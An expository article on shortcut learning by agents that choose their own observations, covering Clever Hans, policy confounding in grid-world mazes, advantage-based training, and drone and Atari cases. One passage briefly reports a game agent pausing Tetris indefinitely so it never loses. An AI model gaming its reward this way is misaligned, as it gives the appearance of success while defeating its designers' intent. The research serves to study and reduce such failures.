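# Shortcut learning by agents that choose their own observations

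## What a shortcut is, and what changes when the agent controls its senses

Shortcut learning occurs when an animal, a person or a machine-learning system passes a test by using a rule that does not require the ability the tester wants to measure. Psychologists, educational researchers and computer scientists have all described cases, including a well-documented early one involving a horse. Agents that move their eyes, their body or a camera, or that choose their own searches, partly decide which evidence they receive, and therefore which shortcuts they can use.

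### Clever Hans and the blinders

In 1904 a Berlin horse called Hans answered questions in arithmetic, spelling, music and the calendar, mostly by tapping with his right forefoot. His owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, had taught him for about four years with wooden pins, a counting frame and rewards of bread and carrots. Strangers got correct answers from Hans while von Osten was away. That September thirteen men, including a circus manager and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, looked for tricks and found none. Stumpf then began a longer investigation. His co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments and gives the full account in *Clever Hans* (1911).

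One set of tests varied whether the questioner knew the answer. When the experimenters showed Hans number cards that nobody else present could see, he tapped the right number in 8% of 49 tests. When the questioner knew the number on the card, Hans was right in 98% of 42 tests. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, against 29 of 31 when the men knew the result. He needed something from the people around him, and the experimenters used the blinders to test whether he got it by sight.

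The questioner stood to the right of Hans, a horse wearing blinders, where Hans could hear but not see him, and asked for a number of taps. He then stepped into view and repeated the problem. Hans accepted the blinders without resistance but strained to see the questioner, and he raged and tore at the lines when the men tried to tie him. As a result, nobody could tell in some trials whether Hans had glimpsed the questioner, and Pfungst put those trials in a separate category. The table shows the share of correct answers in his two series.

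| Blinders | Questioner unseen | Questioner seen | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (15 × 15 cm), 102 trials | 6% of 35 | 89% of 56 | 18% of 11 |
| Small, 108 trials | 24% of 25 | 82% of 44 | 72% of 39 |

All three results for the large blinders come from the same horse wearing the same equipment, so discomfort cannot explain the fall from 89% to 6%.

Earlier trials with small blinders show how easily the result could have been missed. Von Osten had cut the straps because he thought they worried the horse, so the blinders stood out at an angle and covered only the rear part of Hans's field of vision. More than a third of the trials were undecided. Suppose an experimenter counted every trial in which Hans wore blinders and the questioner stayed back as a trial without sight. Adding the 6 correct answers from the unseen trials to the 28 from the undecided ones would give 34 out of 64,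 or about 53%. Hans scored at most 10% when nobody present knew the answer, so 53% would have looked like real arithmetic, somewhat hampered by the harness. According to Pfungst, von Osten did count this way, and several observers made the same mistake.

A rough calculation suggests that Hans saw the questioner in about five of every six undecided trials. This assumes that he answered correctly 82% of the time when he saw the man and 24% of the time when he did not, which would produce his 72% score on those trials. In the large-blinder series, the same pooling has little effect (4 right out of 46, or 9%), because only 11 trials were in doubt.

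The signal was a very small movement. After setting a problem, the questioner bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the expected number, the questioner unknowingly jerked his head up a little, and Hans stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. He asked for 13, stayed bent until he had counted 20, and got 20 taps. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4, stayed bent until 14, and got 14. Twenty-six such tests had similar results. As far as Pfungst could tell, Hans never looked at the objects he was supposed to count or the words he was supposed to read.

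### Shortcuts and intended solutions

The modern vocabulary comes from research on neural networks. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. A decision rule is any mapping from input to output. For agents, it is useful to define a shortcut slightly more concretely, as a decision rule that succeeds on the usual test but fails when someone changes an incidental feature of that test. The intended solution is the method the test's designer wants to measure. A cue is a feature that accompanies reward in training or testing but is not what the task is about. For Hans, the intended solution was to count, the cue was the questioner's head movement, and the shortcut was to tap until the head went up.

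These terms depend on somebody's purpose. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution depends on who is judging, and Hans would have suited a person who wanted a detector of tiny movements. A problem arises when a reader takes the score as evidence of a particular ability, which psychologists discuss as a question of construct validity.

Their toy example shows why more testing of the usual kind does not help. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the experimenters broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned position. At least three rules fit the original pictures: use the shape, use the position, or count the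 white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

Machine-learning researchers normally split their data at random into a training set and a test set. Both sets then come from the same distribution, D, and researchers call the test set independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. The accuracy of a rule h is the probability that h(x) = y for a picture x with label y drawn from D. If the shape rule and the position rule give the same answer on every picture that D can produce, they have the same accuracy. A larger test set drawn from D measures that accuracy more precisely, but it can't distinguish the rules. Only a picture that D never produces, such as a star at the top left, can do that.

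An i.i.d. test is still useful for detecting overfitting, in which a network has in effect memorised its training pictures and fails on new ones. Shortcuts also usually cause some errors on the test, because real cues are seldom perfect. If grass appeared in 95% of cow pictures and in no others, a rule that looked for grass would miss 5% of the cows. The classifier would still score well, and the score would not show where its few errors came from.

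The public demonstrations of Hans had the same structure. Visitors varied the questions a great deal, but somebody who knew the answer almost always stood where the horse could see him. On those trials, the rules "count" and "stop at the jerk" gave the same answer, no matter how many people watched. The two rules gave different answers when only Hans could see the card, or when he wore large enough blinders.

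A shortcut can also rely on a different sense from the one under study. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of maze walls, despite having poor colour vision, but were actually smelling the paint. The story comes from a personal communication from one researcher, so it is more an illustration than a result.

### Policies, trajectories and partial observability

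A picture classifier only answers the input it receives, whereas an agent also acts. Reinforcement learning studies agents that learn from the rewards their actions bring. Its standard formal model, the Markov decision process, has four parts: a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function R. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) defines it this way. A policy, written π, is the rule by which an agent picks its next action from what it has observed. A trajectory is the sequence of states, observations and actions in one run, and the return is the total reward along it, usually with later rewards counting for less.

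Most agents never see the full state. Under partial observability, each observation gives the agent only part of the information about the state, so it may have to remember earlier observations to choose well. *Tactile MNIST* (2025), a set of benchmark tasks for robotic touch, includes a simple example. The program picks a three-dimensional digit at random, and the agent can move a touch sensor and make contact 16 times before the episode ends. The digit's identity is part of the hidden state, and the agent has to infer it from the contacts.

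In such a task, some actions matter mainly for what they reveal. The sensing policy is the part of a policy that decides what to observe next, such as where to look, move or search. Shang and Ryoo (2023), in *Active Vision Reinforcement Learning under Limited Visual Observability*, call this the "sensory policy" and formally distinguish motor actions, which change the state of the world, from sensory actions, which change only the agent's observation of it. In their Atari experiments, the agent played the game while choosing which part of the screen to see. The two kinds of action are rarely so separate for an agent with a body. A horse that steps backward, for example, changes both its position and its view.

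Shang and Ryoo trained both policies on one shared reward, which combined success at the task with a bonus for views that made the agent's last action easy to infer. They report that the sensory policy usually failed to learn from the bonus alone. The agent therefore learns where to look partly from its success at the task. If a shortcut cue helps it succeed, the reward also reinforces looking at that cue.

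Not every failure of a reward-driven agent involves a cue. When Geirhos and colleagues discuss agents, they focus on flawed reward functions that reward the wrong thing, such as one that led an algorithm to pause a game of Tetris so that it would never lose. In the cases that matter most here, the reward may be sound, as it was with the carrots, and the problem lies in the evidence the agent uses to obtain it.

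### Data that depend on the policy

For a fixed dataset, the joint distribution of any feature and the reward, P(feature, reward), exists before learning begins. The learner can use a correlation in it or leave it unused, but cannot alter it. For an agent the corresponding quantity carries the policy as a superscript:

P^π(feature, reward) = the sum of P^π(trajectory) over all trajectories in which that feature occurs with that reward.

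The probability of a trajectory is a product that starts with the probability of the first state and the first observation. Each later step multiplies in three factors: the probability that π picks the action, given what the agent has observed so far; the probability T of the next state; and the probability of the next observation in that state. The environment fixes every factor except the probability of the action. Two agents in the same environment can therefore face different correlations between a feature and the reward.

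The large-blinder figures can be used to estimate the size of the effect. Let v be the share of trials in which Hans sees the questioner, and suppose his success rates stay at 89% when he does and 6% when he doesn't. He then both sees the questioner and answers correctly in 0.89v of trials, and his overall success rate is 0.06 + 0.83v. A horse that never sees the questioner scores 6%, one that sees him half the time scores about 48%, and one that always sees him scores 89%. The problems and questioners are the same in all three cases, and only v changes, which depends in part on how hard the horse tries to see the questioner.

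Textbooks mostly treat the dependence of data on behaviour as a technical difficulty. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) stresses that the physics of a robot's movement ties each sample it collects to the one before, so the samples are neither independent nor drawn from a stable distribution. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) warns that the usual guarantees of generalisation no longer hold once an algorithm changes the environment it works in. In its example, operators reroute traffic in response to a forecast of network congestion, which makes the forecast wrong.

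*An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a related problem and its usual remedy. A network that learns from a fixed set of recorded runs makes small errors, drifts into situations missing from the recordings, and makes larger errors there. Researchers therefore let the network collect its own data, so that training covers most of the states it is likely to reach. This works well against drift, but the training data then depend on the agent's behavior, and situations the agent has stopped visiting can disappear from the data.

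The argument about i.i.d. tests is then even stronger. Running a trained agent for another thousand episodes in its training environment draws another thousand trajectories from the same P^π, so any correlation that the policy produces or exploits will also be present in the new episodes. The distribution also shifts whenever the policy does, even if the designer keeps the environment constant.

Hans's lessons probably contained such a loop. Pfungst conjectured that the horse learned his rule because the pins, balls and spoken number words changed from lesson to lesson, while von Osten always straightened up at the last tap and gave him a carrot only when he stopped there. As Hans improved, von Osten grew less tense, and the movement shrank until practised observers could not see it. Hans's success had changed the cue it depended on. After the tests with blinders, when Hans needed some retraining,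 von Osten's movements became coarser again.

### Three forms of control over sensing

Tummala and Hartmann (2026), in *Active sensing as control over sensory acquisition*, argue that the phrase "active sensing" lumps together three forms of sensory control, which can occur separately or in combination.

Mechanistic control means the agent uses energy to shape the physical signal that reaches its sensor. A sniffing rat, for example, changes the airflow around its nose, which changes the pattern of odour that reaches its receptors.

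Strategic control means that the agent adjusts its sensing based on what it has just sensed and on its internal state. For example, a rat feeling an object with its whiskers uses each contact to decide how to move its head and whiskers next. Attention also counts as strategic control, since an agent can change which signals it processes without moving.

Agentic control concerns who chooses how the sensing is done, and from which options. In teleoperation, a human decides what a distant robot should examine and the robot carries out the movement. Tummala and Hartmann cite an experiment on recognising shapes by touch that also separated choosing a movement from carrying it out. People did better when they chose the movements and an experimenter moved their hand than when they moved their own hand along a path the experimenter had chosen. More choice does not always help, though. In a tactile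 maze, people who chose their own way did worse than people who followed a prescribed one.

The framework is about sensing in general and was not made for shortcuts, but it helps describe what an experimenter has changed. Hans turned his head to bring the questioner into view, which is mechanistic control, and kept turning until he succeeded, which is strategic control. Blinders and short reins limited how he could look, and so reduced his agentic control. This restraint exposed his shortcut, but restraint can also hide one. If an experimenter fixes an animal's head or a robot's camera so that the cue stays out of view, the agent may fall back on the intended solution, or have no solution at all, even though it would find the cue if it could move freely. Tummala and Hartmann raise a similar doubt about laboratory work in general, noting that rats whisk differently and bats call more weakly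 when restrained than when moving freely.

### Three routes to a shortcut

An agent's behaviour can create a correlation that the environment does not otherwise contain, which Suau and colleagues call policy confounding. For example, someone who always finds the lights on when leaving a room can learn to flip the switch without checking, but the habit works only as long as the routine holds. *Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes policy confounding from cases in which the agent has no part in forming the false correlation. The stars and moons example is one of those cases, because the people who made the pictures put the correlation there.

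An agent can also seek out a cue that already exists. Questioners jerked their heads whether or not Hans was looking, and he moved to where he could see it. When the questioner stood directly in front, Hans turned his head and tried desperately to see him, even on short reins. When the questioner stood behind, Hans didn't answer until he had turned far enough round. Pfungst normally stood close to the horse's shoulder, and on the day he stood farther back, Hans moved backward until he had his usual view. Engineers have reason to expect similar behaviour from machines. *Active Visual Perception* (2025), a review of the field, identifies transfer as the main difficulty with sensing policies learned by reinforcement, because such policies may exploit the visual appearance, motion or reward structure of their training environment. The review offers this as a caution and doesn't measure how often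 it happens.

Finally, an agent can gather observations and then ignore them. Geirhos and colleagues point to image classifiers that rely on a single predictive pixel and ignore all other evidence. Ignoring evidence is often right, as when a classifier disregards an object's position because moving the object doesn't change what it is. It is harmful when the task depends on the ignored evidence. An agent in the touch task could, in principle, run its sensor over the whole digit for all 16 contacts and then name it from the first one. The classifiers had no control over their input, so they show only that networks can ignore evidence they are given, not how often agents ignore evidence they chose to collect.

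This last route is the hardest to notice from outside. Hans watched the questioner rather than the counting frame, which could have given a suspicious observer a first clue. An agent that inspects everything but uses almost none of it looks thorough, and its error shows only when somebody changes what it inspected and its answer stays the same.

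## How an agent's own behaviour creates the correlations it relies on

Suau and colleagues use a small simulated maze to explain policy confounding, in which an agent's own routine creates false correlations. Agents in the maze first learn to use the information the task requires, then settle into a routine that works without it and stop using it.

### The Frozen T-Maze

An agent starts at the left of a grid and sees a coloured signal, green or purple, which then disappears. A green goal and a purple goal are at the right-hand end. The agent receives a reward of +1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal, −1 for reaching the other one, and −0.1 for each step. It always sees its own location and can access its past observations. The intended solution is to remember the colour until it chooses a goal.

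With practice, the agent finds a shortest path to each goal. It goes up straight away after a green signal and down after a purple one, then heads right. Its location then reveals the colour, because an agent in the upper row must have seen green. It can forget the signal and still reach the correct goal every time. This works only if the two paths share no cells after the start. The maze has other equally short routes, and an agent that kept switching among them would still have to remember the signal.

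To expose the habit, Suau and colleagues put a patch of ice in the middle of the test maze. An agent that steps on it slides from the upper row to the lower one, or vice versa. It may then end up on the purple path after a green signal, and if it relies on its location, it heads for the purple goal.

The ice only takes the agent to places it could have walked to in the original maze, so this is an out-of-trajectory test. Suau and colleagues illustrate the distinction with an office robot that has learned to fetch coffee and to make copies. When a blocked corridor forces it to go through the printer room to reach the coffee machine, it comes back with copies. The robot could always have taken that route, so the failure is out of trajectory. A wet floor would be a different kind of test, because the robot has never met one.

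### Which information a policy can do without

The theory describes each state with a list of variables. In the T-Maze, the agent's current view does not contain the signal, so Suau and colleagues define the state at step t as the whole history of locations, signal readings and actions up to t. A state representation Φ keeps some of these variables and drops the others. States that differ only in the dropped variables look the same under Φ.

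A representation is Markov if the dropped variables never matter for predicting what an action will bring. For every state s, every action a and every next state s′, it must satisfy two conditions:

R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a)

Pr(Φ(s′) | s, a) = Pr(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a)

Under the first condition, states with the same representation under Φ give the same reward for the same action. Under the second, that action also leads to the same represented next states with the same probabilities. In the T-Maze, the initial signal and the current location together satisfy both conditions. The conditions no longer hold if either variable is removed, so the pair is a minimal Markov representation.

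A π-Markov representation has to satisfy the same conditions only for the states that policy π visits and the actions that π might take there, which can be much easier. If a policy keeps the agent at the start forever, the agent's reward and location never change, so a representation with no variables is π-Markov. A successful policy can also reduce the number of variables needed. Once the agent in the T-Maze follows one fixed path for each colour, location alone is π-Markov from the first move onward.

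Suau and colleagues argue that the best policies are especially likely to make redundant some of the information that the task requires, because an agent following one acts consistently and its past actions determine where it is. An agent that moves at random cannot infer the colour from its location.

### The do-operator and Theorem 1

The theory uses the do-operator from causal inference to separate correlations that the policy has produced from those that belong to the environment. Ordinary conditioning on Φ(s) covers only the states that the policy visits and that share s's values for the variables in Φ. The expression do(Φ(s)) means that those variables are set to those values from outside, so every state with those values counts, whether or not the policy would ever reach it.

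A policy π confounds a representation Φ if, for some states and some action, at least one of these inequalities holds:

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

Pr^π(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a) ≠ Pr^π(Φ(s′) | do(Φ(s)), a)

In the T-Maze, an agent that follows its usual policy receives +1 at the green goal, because it goes there only after a green signal. If somebody places the agent there instead, the reward is +1 or −1 depending on the signal, which the agent's location no longer reveals.

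Confounding occurs when two variables share a common cause, which here is the colour of the signal. Under the rules of the maze, the colour affects the reward at the goal whatever the agent's policy. It affects the agent's location only through the policy, which sends the agent up when the signal is green. The policy therefore makes location and reward correlated, and changing the policy can remove the correlation.

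By Theorem 1, if a representation is good enough for one policy but uses only some of the variables in a minimal Markov representation, then that policy confounds it. The proof is by contradiction. Without confounding, the smaller representation would predict rewards and next states correctly in every state that shares its values, including unvisited ones, so it would be fully Markov. But a minimal Markov representation needs all its variables, so no smaller version of it can be Markov.

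A habit can also add a variable to an agent's representation. Suau and colleagues describe a grid in which the agent sees both its location and a clock. If it always starts in the same cell and makes the same moves, it can infer its location from the time and choose every move by the clock. The clock is useless to an agent that moves in any other way, so no minimal Markov representation contains it.

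None of this proves that a learning algorithm will end up with the shorter representation. A lookup table with a separate entry for every history would never merge two histories with different signals. A neural network does merge states, because it trains on the states its policy visits and learns to ignore inputs that make no difference to its results in those states.

### An illustration of the incentive to remember

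This illustrative calculation does not come from Suau and colleagues. Suppose the agent ends up on the path that belongs to the other colour in a fraction ε of training runs, and ignore the step penalties. An agent that remembers the signal receives a reward of 1 at the goal every time. An agent that uses location alone receives 1 in the ordinary runs and −1 in the others, so its average is (1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε. Remembering the signal therefore raises the average reward by 2ε.

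The last column of the table gives the chance that a batch of training data contains no crossing. When Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a common algorithm, the agents collected 128 steps between updates. The shortest route takes eight steps, so an agent that plays one maze at a time completes about 16 runs per update.

| Share of runs that cross, ε | Location only | Remembering | Gain from remembering | Chance of no crossing in 16 runs |
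|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.02 | 85% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 19% |
| 1 (forced crossing) | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0% |

An agent that has stopped crossing has no incentive to remember. One that crosses in 1% of runs gains an average of only 0.02 per run by remembering, a difference too small to see in most batches. But if an agent that has forgotten is forced to cross, it earns −1 instead of the 1 it used to earn, and this failure is almost impossible to predict from its training score.

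The agent has no incentive to keep the memory, but that alone doesn't explain why the memory is lost. Suau and colleagues point to forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned from earlier data as they train on new data. Late in training, the agent sees the same few trajectories repeatedly, and earlier experience, in which the signal mattered, no longer constrains what the network learns.

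### Tests in three grid worlds

Suau and colleagues trained agents in the Frozen T-Maze and in two other small environments, Key2Door and Diversion. They tested the agents at intervals, both in the training environment and in a variant that forced them off their usual path, and averaged the results over 10 random seeds.

In Key2Door, the agent has to pick up a key near one end of a corridor and open a door at the other end. It sees its location but not whether it has the key. During training it starts near the key, so it always has the key by the time it approaches the door. In the test it starts near the door without the key. An agent that has learned to treat being near the door as a sign that it has the key tries to open the door and fails.

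Diversion shows that the problem does not depend on hidden information. The agent's observation has eight binary digits, seven for its column and one for its row. Its best path stays in the top row, so it can ignore the row digit. In the test, a diversion sign forces it into the bottom row, where it needs that digit to choose the right moves.

The experiments compared two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN. PPO is on-policy, meaning that it learns only from runs its current policy has just produced. DQN is off-policy. It learns from samples of past experiences stored in a replay buffer, so its training data come from a mixture of older and newer policies. In all three environments, the PPO agents' returns at first rose in both the training and test versions, but fell in the test version after the agents had committed to a particular path. The DQN agents performed optimally in both versions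 and continued to do so long after they had found the best policy.

The drop on the ice could have another cause. For example, the network might behave erratically whenever an action has an unexpected result. Suau and colleagues therefore tested the policy directly. They took the stack of observations that a PPO agent receives in each cell of the T-Maze, changed only the signal from green to purple, and measured how much the agent's action probabilities changed.

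Before training, the swap made almost no difference anywhere. After 10,000 steps it had a strong effect in the top right cell, so the agents were using the remembered colour at the end of the maze. By 30,000 steps that effect had weakened, and by 100,000 it was gone, while the effect in the starting cell had grown. The agents had learned the intended solution and then lost it, but their training scores were as good as before.

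### Replay, exploration and noise

If narrow experience causes the problem, broader experience should reduce it. Suau and colleagues first tested this by shrinking DQN's replay buffer. In the icy maze, the agents kept their performance with a buffer of 100,000 experiences but got worse with one of 10,000. A small buffer also hurt performance in the other two environments.

The exploration schedule helps explain the difference. DQN began with entirely random actions and reduced their share to zero over the first 20,000 steps. By step 30,000, a buffer that holds 10,000 steps contains nothing from that period, while one that holds 100,000 still contains all of it at step 100,000. A standard buffer discards its oldest contents first, so a larger one may only delay the loss if training runs long enough. Suau and colleagues suggest that better rules for choosing what to keep could help.

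Continued exploration also worked. When the experimenters kept DQN's share of random actions at 0.1 instead of letting it fall to zero, agents with the small buffer could still cope with the ice. PPO has no setting that fixes this share, so the experimenters added noise to the environment by replacing the agent's chosen action with a random one 20% of the time. PPO's performance in the icy maze then no longer fell after the agent had found the best policy. At that rate, about 83% of eight-step runs include at least one random action, although some of those actions will match the agent's own choice.

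Exploration and noise also helped in Diversion, but neither solved the problem in Key2Door. Suau and colleagues do not explain why, though figures from *Breaking Habits*, a 2025 follow-up, suggest an answer. It uses a slightly different Key2Door, in which the agent can see whether it has the key and can only move left or right. With only two actions, an agent that always chooses the best one still takes it 90% of the time when 20% of its choices are replaced at random. The follow-up estimates that an agent taking the best action 90% of the time has less than about a 0.1% chance of being next to the door without the key, compared with 16.8% for an agent that moves at random. In the T-Maze, one or two stray moves can put the agent on the other path, but to reach the door without the key in Key2Door, it has to miss the key and then travel the whole corridor.

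Another remedy is to vary where the agent starts learning. *Explore-Go* (2024) does this by beginning each training episode with a period of pure exploration. In a toy task designed for the purpose, training on more of the reachable states stopped the agent from relying on a false correlation between the background colour and the best action. On Procgen, a set of video games with automatically generated levels, generalisation improved in some games but not in others.

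Exploration broadens an agent's experience, but it can be dangerous for a physical machine, and enough noise changes which policy is best. For example, if an agent may stumble at any moment, its best route stays well back from a cliff, even if the shortest path runs along the edge. Suau and colleagues present these measures as partial remedies and say they have no complete solution. They also leave open how far policy confounding occurs in more realistic settings, since they built the three grid worlds to show the effect clearly.

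### The advantage function

*Breaking Habits* examines a detail of how on-policy agents learn. After each batch of experience, a policy-gradient method such as PPO adjusts the network to make the actions it took more or less likely, and each action gets a weight. The simplest weight is the Q-value, Q(s, a), which is the return to expect after taking action a in state s. Most methods use the advantage instead:

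A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the expected return from state s under the current policy. Researchers normally subtract it to make the learning signal less noisy. The follow-up argues that subtracting it also counteracts policy confounding.

Suppose the network has a representation Φ that merges several states, such as "next to the door" with and without the key. V is then an average over all of them, weighted by how often the policy visits each. The paper's main theorem rewrites the advantage as a product:

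A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃)

P(s, a | Φ(s)) is the probability of this state-action pair among all pairs that look the same under Φ, and Q̃ is the average Q-value of the other pairs. The first factor is close to one for rare pairs and close to zero for a pair that makes up nearly all of the agent's experience, which reduces that pair's weight.

In the paper's Key2Door example, the agent is next to the door, and its representation contains only its location. Moving right with the key earns 1, so its Q-value is 1 under any policy. Under a random policy, the agent has the key and moves right with probability 0.832 × 0.5 = 0.416. The advantage is 1 − 0.416 = 0.584 multiplied by a second factor of about 0.52, which gives 0.305. When the agent takes the best action 90% of the time, the advantage falls to 0.006. Moving right without the key has a Q-value of 0 under both policies,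 but its advantage falls from −0.695 to −0.994.

With Q-values, every successful visit to the door pushes the network equally hard towards "move right here", regardless of the key. These visits fill the training batches as the agent improves. With advantages, the push nearly disappears once success is routine. This gives a reason for the forgetting, which a zero incentive alone could not explain.

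Rarity is only part of the explanation. Between the two policies, the first factor falls about sixfold, from 0.584 to roughly 0.1, while the second falls about tenfold. The second factor shrinks because a competent agent that steps left with the key can turn round and still earn about 0.95. A large negative weight on moving right without the key also has no effect in a batch where the agent never does this. Much of the protection seems to come from not changing a policy that already works.

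The experiments used PPO and REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, in the same three grid worlds, again with 10 seeds. PPO agents that learned from advantages did well in both the training and test versions, while those that learned from Q-values did badly in the test versions. REINFORCE gave similar results.

PPO fails these tests, as noted earlier, even though it uses advantages by default. *Breaking Habits* attributes the failure to normalisation, a step in most versions of PPO that rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard spread before the update. This restores the size of advantages that had become small. In Key2Door, PPO agents with normalisation did not perform well in the test version. Larger batches, which are more likely to include rare cases, helped agents that learned from Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the T-Maze.

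The results of swapping the signal in the T-Maze fit the argument. After 100,000 steps, agents trained on Q-values ignored the signal except at the start, while agents trained on advantages used it throughout the maze. The Q-value agents also always took the top path after green and the bottom path after purple, whereas the advantage agents kept varying their routes. An agent that varies its routes cannot infer the colour from its location, so training on advantages may preserve the memory mainly by keeping the agent's behaviour varied. The comparison does not separate that effect from the direct effect of the weights on what the network represents.

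The theorem assumes that the Q-values come from actual returns and therefore reflect the full state. The formula would not hold in this form if a network estimated the Q-values from the same incomplete representation. The analysis covers only discrete states and actions, and the paper draws no conclusions about more complex environments. Each training run took less than five minutes on a laptop.

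### Earlier cases of the same kind

Before the term existed, researchers had found agents whose success depended on following their usual trajectories. An early case came from the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games used to test agents' general ability. The original console had no source of random numbers, so in nearly every game the same sequence of joystick moves from the start always produces the same result. An agent can therefore score well by memorising a sequence and ignoring the screen.

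In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) tested this with an algorithm called the Brute, which repeats the best run it has found so far and occasionally tries a random action. They then introduced "sticky actions", where the game has a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The table shows average scores for the Brute and DQN with and without sticky actions.

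| Game | Brute, no noise | Brute, sticky | DQN, no noise | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without noise, the Brute beat DQN in two of the five games, scoring about twice as high. Sticky actions cut its score in Asterix by more than 95% but hardly affected DQN. The Brute shows that the games rewarded memorised sequences, but its designers built it to exploit this, so it does not show that ordinary learning agents were memorising. DQN's small losses suggest that it mostly was not memorising in these games.

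Machado and colleagues also found that changing only the start of a game is a weak safeguard. Researchers had tried starting after a random number of idle steps, or from a random point in a human player's game. The rest of the game is still just as predictable, and methods like the Brute still do well.

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) found that ordinary agents used a cue of this type. Agents were trained on 47 levels of the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, with a reward for moving forward, and tested on 11 others. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most influence a network's output, highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the corner of the screen. Agents shown only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points. The timer can guide an agent through a level only if the agent reaches each obstacle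 at the same time on every run, so the agent's own consistency makes the timer informative.

Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training raised the average score on new levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. These gains of about 10% are real but modest. The timer was probably not the only such cue, since the maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, which slide backward as the character moves forward. That link comes largely from how the game draws its scenery, and it depends less on the agent's policy than the link with the timer does.

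In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) took agents that could already make simulated robots walk or run well and had each one take over in the middle of another agent's successful run. They trained 160 agents, 10 for each combination of four robot bodies and four training methods, and counted a run as a failure if the simulator stopped it, for example because the robot had fallen. The agent that had produced a run could almost always continue from the point of takeover, so the positions were recoverable.

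On Humanoid, a two-legged body that is hard to balance, PPO agents failed 3.9% of the time when started from points in their own runs and 81.6% of the time when started from points in the runs of other PPO agents. For SAC, a method that rewards varied behaviour during training, the failure rate rose from 0.92% to 38.0%. In both cases, the other agents differed only in the random seed of their training. Each agent had learned its own way of holding its upper body to keep its balance, and had little experience of any other posture. On Ant, a four-legged body, failure rates stayed between about 2% and 10%.

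Suau and colleagues count this as a simple form of policy confounding. The relay test shows that agents depend on their usual trajectories but, unlike the signal swap in the T-Maze, it does not identify a variable that they wrongly ignore or rely on. An agent may also fall because it has never practised recovering from that posture.

Lan and colleagues tested a remedy that fits both explanations. They restarted some training runs from states that the agent had visited earlier in its own training, choosing states from which the agent now predicted poor performance. On Humanoid, this cut the failure rate of SAC agents in other SAC agents' runs from 38.0% to 5.8%, with no loss in ordinary performance. Restarting from randomly chosen old states reduced the rate only to 19.7%. Starting from the runs of a single other agent raised it to 55.7%, perhaps because the agent overfitted to those runs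 too. With the runs of 16 other agents, the rate was 13.2%.

Agents that plan have a related weakness. MuZero learns a model of its environment and uses it to search through possible moves. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) reports that this model generalises poorly when used to evaluate unseen policies. The search partly avoids the problem because it concentrates on moves that the agent's current policy is already likely to choose, where the model is more accurate. This keeps the agent's play reliable but limits how much the model can help it find a better policy.

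In all these cases the agents collected their own data. Imitation learners that copy past actions can make similar mistakes, but the false correlation is already in recordings that somebody else made.

### Evidence from larger environments

Work from 2026 on larger tasks has found related effects, but it has not repeated the grid-world experiments at scale. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines confounding in Atari games. An algorithm that learns from short segments of play has no information about what happened before each segment. Those earlier events are the confounder, because they can influence both the agent's actions and its later rewards and so create a false correlation between the two. This can happen even if the agent has not settled into a single routine.

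Drone racing is a closer parallel to the T-Maze. Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, report that policies trained on a single racetrack "effectively memorize a single trajectory". One drone crashed when the researchers added a gate along the path it already flew. Another turned the wrong way on an unfamiliar track.

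The added gate lay on the drone's usual path, so a drone that replayed its motor commands should have passed through it. The crash suggests that the policy responded to the gates, but used them to track its progress around the familiar lap. This is an inference from one demonstration, which was not a pure out-of-trajectory test because adding a gate changes the environment as well as what the drone sees.

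Green and colleagues then trained a single policy on many tracks in parallel and replaced each track once the drone stopped improving on it, which is also the stage at which the grid-world agents began to lose what they had learned. On unseen tracks, this policy succeeded 69.8% of the time when it received the drone's exact state and 60.8% when it worked mainly from camera images, while policies trained on one track failed every attempt. Giving the policy a memory lowered its combined score for success and speed by about 13%, probably because the drone's current observation already contained nearly everything the policy needed.

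How the tracks varied also mattered. Replacing tracks at random moments was slightly worse than never replacing them, while replacing them when progress had stopped improved the score by about 10%. Training on tracks with gates in completely random positions gave half the score of training on tracks laid out along smooth, flyable curves. The general policy was also about 15% slower than policies trained for each test track, so a drone that flies only one course still does better with the habit.

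## How choosing where to look turns a hard test into an easy one

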